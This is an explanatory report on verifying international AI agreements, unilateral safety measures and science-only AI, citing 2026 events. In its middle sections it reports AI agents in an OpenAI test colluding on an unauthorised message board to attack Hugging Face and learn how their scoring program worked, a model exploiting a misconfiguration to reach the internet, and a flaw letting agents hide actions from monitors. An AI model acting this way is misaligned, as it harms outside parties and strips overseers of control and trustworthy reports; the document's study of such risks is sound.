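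In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither ratified the treaty. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit. The dispute arose partly because the hot rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the seismic signal than the cold, old rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American one of the same size. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment, and the treaty took effect in 1990. Many seismologists had understood the geology for years. The bigger change was that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was willing to let American instruments in.

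In 1996 states agreed on a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. Its monitoring stations detected North Korea's first test in 2006, an explosion smaller than a kiloton. The system planned in 1958 was meant to identify only explosions of about five kilotons or more. But the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never taken effect. The main obstacle has been political, whereas poor instruments helped to limit the 1963 treaty.

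### Counting silos and hiding warheads

In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's proposal that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air. Five years later American satellites began taking the photographs without permission. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile silos and submarine launch tubes, which they could count in satellite photographs, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, which the photographs couldn't show, and both went on to add more. What satellites could photograph partly determined what the agreement covered, though the United States also wanted to keep its lead in missiles with several warheads.

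*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, credits new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. The treaty allowed inspectors to watch the gates of a missile factory. Soviet leaders before Gorbachev had refused such access for decades, so he again deserves much of the credit. The treaty ended in 2019, five years after the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, an accusation Russia denied. In the model's terms, the United States was confident it had caught a violation but couldn't make the penalty large enough to stop Russia.

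Warheads are a harder problem because an inspector who measured one closely could learn how to build it. To avoid this, researchers led by a group at Princeton devised a test that fires neutrons through an object at a set of detectors. More neutrons get through where the object is thinner. Before the test, the host secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a real warhead would bring every detector to the same total. If 300 neutrons should reach one detector and 600 another, the host preloads 700 and 400. With a real warhead, both end up at 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about its shape, whereas a fake produces uneven totals.

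The host could preload the detectors to suit a fake, so the inspector also tests a warhead known to be real and randomly chooses which set of detectors to use for each object. The researchers tested the method on metal cubes in 2016, but no treaty has used it. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Technology has mostly determined which nuclear limits states could consider, but when they accepted those limits has depended on politics.

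### What outsiders can see

Chips are harder to monitor than missiles because they have many ordinary uses. A data centre that runs a chatbot can look much like one that trains a banned model.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to look for secret data centres and training runs. A state can use five of them without the suspect's permission:

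- satellite and infrared images
- reports from insiders
- estimates of electricity use
- customs records
- records of large payments

Three of the methods require the suspect state to give inspectors access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The other two require rules on chip design so that chips report their location or any forbidden use.

Insiders can reveal things that satellites would miss. Wasil and colleagues cite three who revealed in 2016 that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards for the three. But each method has a weakness. A state could build a data centre underground or inside a power station, pump its heat into a lake, or buy chips through shell companies. Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods so that one covers the gaps in another.

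Outside methods work well only for large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. It also cites work by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which used public sources to locate 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and a spy agency could do better. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but ownership doesn't show where the chips are.

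### Inside the data centre

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four questions:

- Did the operator do the computing it declared?
- Did that computing follow the rules?
- Did known data centres also do anything undeclared?
- Are there hidden data centres?

Verification is only as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If three independent methods each have a 30 percent chance of detecting undeclared work at a known site, together they have a 66 percent chance. But if the only check for hidden sites has a 15 percent chance of finding one, a cheat will build a hidden site, and the deal fails the 20 percent test.

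Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. These need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know the secret. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a year, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will. With 20 people, the chance is about 10 percent. Interviews and whistleblowing would therefore become less useful if AI systems took over more of the work, because fewer people would know about a violation.

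Two layers use devices that inspectors attach to the data centre. Network taps copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips, and other sensors measure things like power use. Inspectors can also re-run random pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. If an operator divides its work into 1,000 pieces and fakes 50 of them, inspectors who re-run ten have a 40 percent chance of catching at least one fake, provided that re-running a faked piece always exposes it. Baker and colleagues warn that a clever operator might be able to fake results that pass this check, and that inspectors would need further tests to spot them.

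Re-running declared work doesn't reveal work the operator didn't declare, so inspectors also have to account for the rest of the machine's time and power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that if inspectors used only a power meter, an operator could hide computing equal to at least 41 percent of a machine's capacity. It also found that strict extra conditions, including re-running the declared work, cut the most an operator could hide to about 6 percent.

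The last layer uses security features inside the AI chips, which could keep a signed record of what code they ran and on what data. This would give inspectors the clearest view, but they would be relying on hardware that a suspect state owns and may have made. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel chip component in 2020, and that researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Many hardware flaws can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

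### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

A state that opens its data centres to a rival risks losing its models, military plans and citizens' data. Harack and colleagues propose a system in which the inspectors never see any of this:

1. While the data centre works, verification hardware records a short code calculated from the data and programs it uses. The code doesn't reveal the data, but changing the data would change the code.
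2. Later, the operator brings the original data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there recalculate the code. If it matches, the operator has brought the real data.
4. The computers run the inspecting state's tests, which also stay secret so that the operator can't prepare for them.
5. Both sides see only the result.

The codes could come from confidential computing, a feature of existing chips that is supposed to keep data secret while a chip works on it, or from new devices on the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines such a device but doesn't deal with hidden data centres.

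The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have shown that organisations can inspect each other's code and run it on private data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks this approach is good enough for today's commercial models but not safe for state secrets, because a determined great power could probably break it.

Private companies are also building prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's pilot system for re-running work on a rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo names Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as models to follow. It builds these systems, so it has an interest in governments wanting them. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including the failures.

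The methods differ in the access they need and in how soon they could be ready:

| Method | What it measures | Access needed | Today | Time for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, customs and payment records | Buildings, heat, purchases | None | Works for large sites | Better detection of small sites may never come |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Private contact with staff | Ready, but of uncertain value | Little |
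| Inspectors and cameras | Chips, tampering, activity | Entry to each site | Existing technology | Almost none after a treaty |
| Network taps and sensors | Data traffic, power use | Devices inside each site | Designs and pilots | Perhaps several months |
| Security features in chips | Which code ran on which data | Chips with secure features | Good enough for commercial secrets | Several years for new features |
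| Neutral data centre | Whether declared work obeyed the rules | A site that both sides guard | Doesn't exist | A few years |

Harack and colleagues estimated the times for the hardware, assuming that governments make a serious effort. The figure of several months for taps and sensors is the most doubtful. Harack and colleagues say that nobody knows how long it would take to install the network devices widely, and Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems.

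### A draft treaty

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their report applies this to three tasks: finding chips, checking that they aren't training large models, and certifying tests of models. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately, while chips that report their own location would need more work.

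One way to locate a chip is to send it a message from several servers and time the replies. A signal in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. But the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and MIRI warns that a well-funded attacker could extract the key from a current chip and use it to fake the location. Certifying tests is harder still, because AI systems gain new abilities faster than people learn to measure them.

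Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn these ideas into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. They presented it at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It measures training runs by the total number of calculations:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
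- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², it is free.

The upper limit on training computation is lower than the amount used for some existing models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, while engineers developed chips that could automatically report how they were being used.

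An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, a cluster at the limit of 16 chips would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. Fifty such clusters, worth $25 million, could reach it in about a month if they could work together over the internet without losing speed. Harack and colleagues assume that training spread over many sites will become nearly this efficient, because they want their proposals to work even if it does.

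### Hidden chips and cheaper training

Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but would get harder to enforce over time. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need 16 in eight years. It would need only 10,000, the size of the smallest site satellites can reliably find, in about two years. At the slower rate in the OpenAI estimate that Ngo cited, the reductions to 10,000 and 16 chips would take about four and sixteen years.

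Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips would be the first part to fail. Inspectors can keep watching a known chip however small the limit gets, and new chips come from so few factories that states could track them. But smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings to search. If states track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins. Delaying the treaty makes that search larger, because companies keep selling untracked chips.

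To slow the decline, Scher and colleagues would ban some research on AI algorithms and monitor the researchers through interviews and spying. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. These measures would seriously restrict scientific freedom, and an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre. Baker and colleagues don't expect any verification system to work forever. They see verification as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

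Ambiguous evidence would also make cheating hard to prove. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this method. If 5 of 1,000 data centres were cheating, a test that caught 90 percent of cheats but wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest sites would raise about 54 alarms, of which only 4 or 5 would be real. Inspectors would need a second test before anyone imposed a penalty.

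### Who has to install the check?

One laboratory can invent a sensor, but a treaty that relies on it needs it installed in every data centre that matters. This is easier for devices inside new chips, because few companies design them. In July 2025 the Trump administration recommended exploring ways to verify the location of exported AI chips, though Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) reported that the method and the cost were still undecided. For older chips, each owner would have to let someone attach a device or move the chips to a monitored site. A country that refused could host work that others had banned.

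Some devices could also give their controllers too much power. Chips that cannot run without approval would be very effective for enforcing a treaty, but whoever issued the approval could withhold it to shut down a rival's hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before any shutdown. That protects the chip owners, but if one of those parties is the state that broke the rules, it could block the shutdown.

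Harack and colleagues think that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, and that five years of serious work would let them verify rules on computing in data centres. They expect only limited progress on verifying rules for AI weapons, because the devices are mobile and armies want to keep them secret.

Yet the US and China reached an understanding about weapons in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Governments can make promises that nobody can check, especially promises they would want to keep anyway, and commanders have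 their own reasons not to let a machine start a war. Limits on AI training would be more tempting to break, so they would need better checks.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. A sensor can make a deal easier to reach, but both sides still have to want one. The United States and China have made slow progress even on measures that need little new equipment. In September 2026, their officials discussed an emergency system for warning each other about serious AI incidents. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that the system was still not working and that the two governments mostly relied on direct contact between senior officials.

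## Which measures against AI risk can one developer or state take alone?

Until governments agree on a deal, each state, and each frontier developer (one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models), has to work out what it can achieve by itself. Seven measures come up often in this debate:

| Measure | Who must act | Who can undo it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning and securing one's own models | One developer | That developer, or a thief who copies a model and removes its safeguards | Everyone, but only from that developer's models |
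| Letting in outside evaluators | One developer and one evaluator | The developer, by narrowing their access | Outsiders' ability to check its claims |
| Publishing safety methods | One developer to publish, the others to use them | Nobody can unpublish a method, but any company can stop using it | Everyone, from the models of the companies that use it |
| Pausing one's own training | One developer | That developer, or rivals who carry on | Time for its own safety work |
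| Industry-wide pacing | Every frontier developer, or their governments | Any developer that breaks ranks | Time for everyone's safety work |
| Limits on computing power | The few states that control the chip supply | Smugglers, new chipmakers or those states | Everyone, from developers that can't get enough chips |
| Hardening society | Software suppliers and millions of owners | Anyone who stops maintaining the defences | Possible victims, whoever's AI attacks them |

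One company can align its models, give evaluators access or pause its training without anyone else's agreement. How much this helps the rest of the world depends on what its rivals do, and several events in 2026 gave some evidence about that.

### How one company's failure reached outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR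 thought the main aim was to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI could have prevented the break-in on its own, with better isolation or better-behaved agents. Hugging Face could have had stronger defences, but it had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

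Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. He admitted that similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

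Damage caused by another company's agents would be the same even if Anthropic's own models behaved perfectly. If five developers each had a 10 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous model in a given year, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 41 percent. Making one developer's models perfectly safe would lower that only to 34 percent, while halving the risk at all five would lower it to 23 percent.

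Making one developer's models safe reduces the overall risk more if those models are much more dangerous than other developers' models. Suppose the leader has a 30 percent chance of losing control of its models, four other developers have a 3 percent chance each, and these risks are independent. Making the leader's models safe then cuts the chance that at least one developer loses control from 38 to 11 percent.

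An aligned model might also help defend against a misaligned one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei predicts that well-directed AI will be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI. But its owner must be able to use it, and otto.barten and Martin's point about the legal limits on defenders applies here. Hugging Face also disclosed the July attack only after it was over.

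### Letting evaluators in

Amodei's essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether the developer keeps its safety promises. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately but couldn't take the other two alone, because they need rivals and governments to agree.

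He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can withdraw its invitation to the evaluators, while a bank can't send its supervisor away.

Evaluators have already found weaknesses that outsiders couldn't have seen. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the repairs.

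The access may also be narrower than Amodei promised. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but argues that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

The practice is spreading in a weaker form. On 29 September, about two weeks after Amodei's first essay, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, with no new regulatory requirements. Each company is supposed to have:

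- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they enter computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company could therefore choose an auditor it expected to be lenient, and nobody could easily compare the results. The companies met government officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord provides no legal penalty for missing these deadlines.

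### Why a cheap method can spread

One developer can publish a safety method alone, but the method makes another company's models safer only if that company uses it. Whether it does depends largely on the alignment tax, which is the extra expense or lost performance that comes with using the method.

A company also gains something from safer models, such as fewer embarrassing failures and fewer lawsuits. It has a selfish reason to adopt a method when this private gain is larger than the tax. Suppose that the gain is worth 8 percent of revenue to one developer and 6, 4, 2 and 1 percent to four others, and that the method halves the 10 percent risk each developer poses:

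| Alignment tax | Developers that adopt | Chance that at least one loses control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of revenue | None | 41% |
| 5% | 2 | 34% |
| 3% | 3 | 31% |
| 0.5% | All 5 | 23% |

In this example, a researcher who cuts the tax from 5 percent to 0.5 percent does more good than a developer that makes its own models perfectly safe. The researcher also doesn't need anyone's permission. Cutting the tax is one of the few ways a single actor can change what many others choose to do without power over them.

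Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, is a possible case. *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, a page of excerpts from an earlier essay of his, includes his claim that other AI companies have since adopted aspects of it. This is plausible, since customers prefer a model whose behaviour they can predict. But Amodei has an interest in saying so, and "aspects" could cover most of the method or very little of it.

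Methods that put a company at a large disadvantage are unlikely to spread like this. Waiting months before using a new model, for example, slows a company down, and the benefit mostly goes to other people. Companies probably wouldn't adopt such methods without a law, or at least heavy pressure.

Amodei thinks staff can also put pressure on companies. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this competition a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi worries that applicants may name a practice only to fit in, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits, but he thinks the effect is usually good.

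### The pauses of 2026

For a few years, the best-known promise to stop alone came from Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards it needs before it develops more capable models, and it had pledged to pause development if it lacked them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy. Semafor reported that version 3.0 dropped the pledge and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026).

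Both companies then paused some of their work anyway:

- **August, OpenAI.** After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run of this type until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).
- **August, Anthropic.** The company halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).
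- **September, OpenAI.** A research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, used teams of agents to look for holes in its own defences, and resumed on 1 October.
- **November, Anthropic.** Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

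Anthropic used the November delay, which it said no safety incident had caused, to move staff into security work. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which makes its models harder to steal or misuse whether or not any other company slows down.

The effect on the wider race is smaller and depends on who pauses, because the most capable model comes from whichever developer is furthest ahead, as in a best-shot problem. If a developer with a three-month lead pauses for six weeks, the world's best model improves six weeks later, and the developer keeps about half its lead. If its lead is only two weeks, a rival catches up after two weeks, and the remaining four weeks of the pause cause no further delay. A pause by the developer in second place doesn't delay the most capable model.

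This assumes that rivals advance at a steady pace. They would slow down if they depended on copying the leader, and they might speed up if they saw a chance to overtake it. It also helps explain the rule in version 3.0, since a developer without a significant lead would be pausing mostly for the sake of pausing.

### A norm or a gift to rivals?

Supporters of these pauses can point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Amodei's plan within days and promised to let in evaluators too. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. If the leading company can pause without going bankrupt, other companies will find it harder to claim that pausing is impossible. Amodei thinks a company sets a stronger example when it is in the lead, though he admits that being ahead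 also speeds up the whole field.

Critics say that a pause by one firm mainly helps its competitors. Amodei himself called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. They are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week pause uses up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a warning, from the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. It also quotes Amodei's estimate that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

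Google has kept releasing frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile and partisan account, counts four new ones between mid-October and 18 November. But this is weak evidence that Google ignored Amodei's call for pacing, because he defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and doesn't ask companies to stop releasing them. His own company, Anthropic, released two models on 9 November.

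The year's record better supports the idea that admitting evaluators spreads from one company to another than the idea that pausing does. OpenAI agreed to admit evaluators after Anthropic did, and outside auditors then became part of the accord. But OpenAI's two pauses followed its own accidents, and both began before Amodei first published anything about pausing alone, in November. By early December, no other company had announced that it was copying Anthropic's delay, though the delay had been public for only a few days.

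Outsiders also cannot easily tell how long a pause really lasts. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original start date and the new one, and alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The writer still believes the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators inside the company could settle the matter, which is why Amodei calls them the key step for verifying promises to slow down.

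### Slowing everyone down

Amodei's main worry about speed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. He says today's models can't do this without people but may be able to soon. In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

He therefore wants a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period that exempts safety work, and he wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every company. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer he is willing to wait if his rivals have to wait too.

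Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that self-improving AI needs six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models to become dangerously capable. Six 14-day waits would then add 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter, because Anthropic could continue its research with the previous model during each wait.

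Competition law generally stops rival companies from voluntarily agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei says only that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support. Employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which his essay links to where he describes his goal of building AI at a balanced rate. Employees can't bind their employers, but signing together lets people at rival companies see how many others agree with them, and any who resigned would be expensive to replace.

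Congress could bind every American developer with one law, which makes the US government a chokepoint actor here. The dispute is over who would write the law and who would oversee the regulator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for profit invites the worst outcomes, but asks whether an industry should police itself when the man proposing the rules runs the company that is winning. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that rules aimed at developers with large legal departments would let established companies shut out newcomers, and that nobody would control the officials holding the off switch. Amodei agrees that no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely.

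President Trump has so far rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes his reply that "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that Beijing called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". China's reaction makes sense, because a government is unlikely to accept a slowdown proposed by a rival that also says it intends to stay ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese companies stealing or copying American models, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States.

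Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the US and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Before he travelled to Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims would limit how fast anyone trains AI.

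VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the understanding on military AI reached at the Shenzhen meeting isn't in any written statement released afterwards. At a summit in the same city, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Without an agreement to slow down and ways to verify it, each side can only hold back and hope the other does too, or threaten to sabotage the other's projects.

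### What a state can do with chips

Limiting computing power requires fewer parties, because the few countries that control key steps in chip production can slow a foreign developer without its agreement. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits again, extending them to more of the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to the Straits Times, Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own chips.

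A state could require its own companies to get a licence for very large training runs. In the United States, this would be the quickest way to slow American developers, but Chinese developers could continue with the chips they have. Export controls on chips slow Chinese developers but leave American ones free to race. Neither measure makes models safer, though both can give people time to make them safer. The time gained shrinks as algorithms improve.

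### Hardening society

The last measure in the table reduces the damage a dangerous AI can do, no matter who built it. It includes repairing software, screening DNA orders and keeping hospitals and power stations running during an attack. It works without knowing which developer will fail, a big advantage over a measure that covers only one company's models, but it needs far more people to act.

OpenAI's search for holes in its own defences shows that a repair can depend on many people. Its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a program that compresses data for many websites. The flaw could let an attacker run code on affected systems. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. Makers of other programs and owners of websites then had to install it, much as with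 Log4j.

The botnet that Amodei fears could succeed with a small share of the world's machines, so protecting single websites isn't enough to prevent it. If an attacker needs a million computers and 50 million have the same unrepaired flaw, their owners would have to repair more than 98 percent of them to stop the attack. Automatic updates from a few large suppliers are probably the only realistic way to get close to that share, and even they can't reach machines that nobody maintains.

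## What can science-only AI change, and through whom?

A science-only AI could help engineer software repairs and DNA-order screening, but someone would still have to install the repairs and run the checks. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagined that an AI had already solved theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing (building objects with each atom in a chosen place), and asked how anyone would use that to produce a better future.

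They left the question open but explained why it is hard. Someone first has to turn a useful task into a precise one that makes no reference to people. If the AI has no human model, people have to do this themselves or use another system that also lacks one. Even a system that carried out such tasks perfectly wouldn't contain its users' values, so giving it to a few people or to everyone wouldn't obviously lead to a future they valued.

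Suppose a developer wants to keep its AI agents isolated from one another, as OpenAI failed to do in July 2026. Its engineers could ask a science-only AI for a program and a proof that no agent can send another a network message. If the engineers forget that agents can also leave notes in a shared folder, the proof will be correct, but the agents will still be able to communicate.

MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* presented the essay as a call to prioritise approaches that work well without human models. How much priority they deserve depends on what systems built this way could achieve, which critics discussed almost immediately.

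### Shah's two futures

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later worked at DeepMind, replied in a 2019 comment. He didn't dispute the reasoning about risk, but he thought developers should accept that AI systems will have human models and work out how to deal with them.

Shah began with how much information an AI needs to do what its user wants. Each bit halves the number of possible behaviours. If an AI could behave in a million ways and only one was right, it would need about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly over a million. An instruction to avoid large side effects might supply three bits, which would leave more than 100,000 possibilities. Shah argued that an AI with enough bits to be very useful would understand people well, even if nobody had tried to teach it about them, so there would be a limit to how useful an AI without that understanding could be.

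Keeping human models out therefore works only if nobody builds the most useful systems until researchers have made human models safe. Shah saw two futures in which that could happen.

In one scenario, a single actor makes a sudden leap in ability, carries out a pivotal act and then chooses not to build anything more useful. Safety research on systems without human models would matter mostly before the act, since afterwards the actor could take its time. At that stage, the AI would have to help its operators take control of the world without considering how society would respond to any step. The operators would have to rely on plans that people had devised, and the AI would supply powerful technology for particular parts. Shah thought this would be especially difficult, though he admitted he was relying mostly on intuition. The safety measures would also have to be loose enough to let the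 AI help.

In the other future, governments coordinate strongly enough to stop anyone building dangerous AI. Shah had no firm view on how likely that was, but guessed that most other people were pessimistic.

His argument is about protection from other people's AI. Whether a new medicine is worth having doesn't depend on which of the two futures occurs. Hubinger thinks that AI for protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, so a science-only system might be an acceptable substitute for people who mainly want such gains. He adds that the gains could give the operator a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that nobody could challenge, and pay for heavy investment in aligning other kinds of AI. The operator would still have to decide what to do with its lead.

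The two futures are also connected. States would find it easier to coordinate if they could check on one another, and building the equipment for those checks is partly an engineering problem. Shah's comment doesn't address whether a science-only AI could help bring about the second future in this way.

### Would selfish developers choose it?

In December 2022, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* argued that developers could keep an AI in a sandbox where it could learn only what they chose to teach it. They would remove clocks, network connections and sources of randomness, so that the computer behaved in exactly the same way every time. Only random hardware errors would remain, and the post argued that nobody can learn anything from pure noise. One commenter pointed out a small exception, since the effect of a cosmic ray on a stored number gives a clue to how the machine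 stores numbers.

Under a test borrowed from another forum user, the training data should contain nothing that would be less likely in a universe where silicon-based octopuses had built the AI and atoms followed a different physics. Go passes this test because an AI can master it by playing against itself.

One reader objected that nobody had offered a plausible plan for how a system that doesn't know people exist could be used to deal with someone else building an unrestricted AI the following year. The author replied that the sandbox would reduce performance little or not at all, so even selfish developers would use it. A further objection was that they would stop using it once they wanted to improve medicine.

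The sandbox might hardly slow the computer down, but the AI's ignorance would rule out many of the jobs that customers pay for. A critic compared a team whose AI understands people, language, technology and the economy with a team whose AI knows about none of them. The second team is at a disadvantage even if its computers run just as fast.

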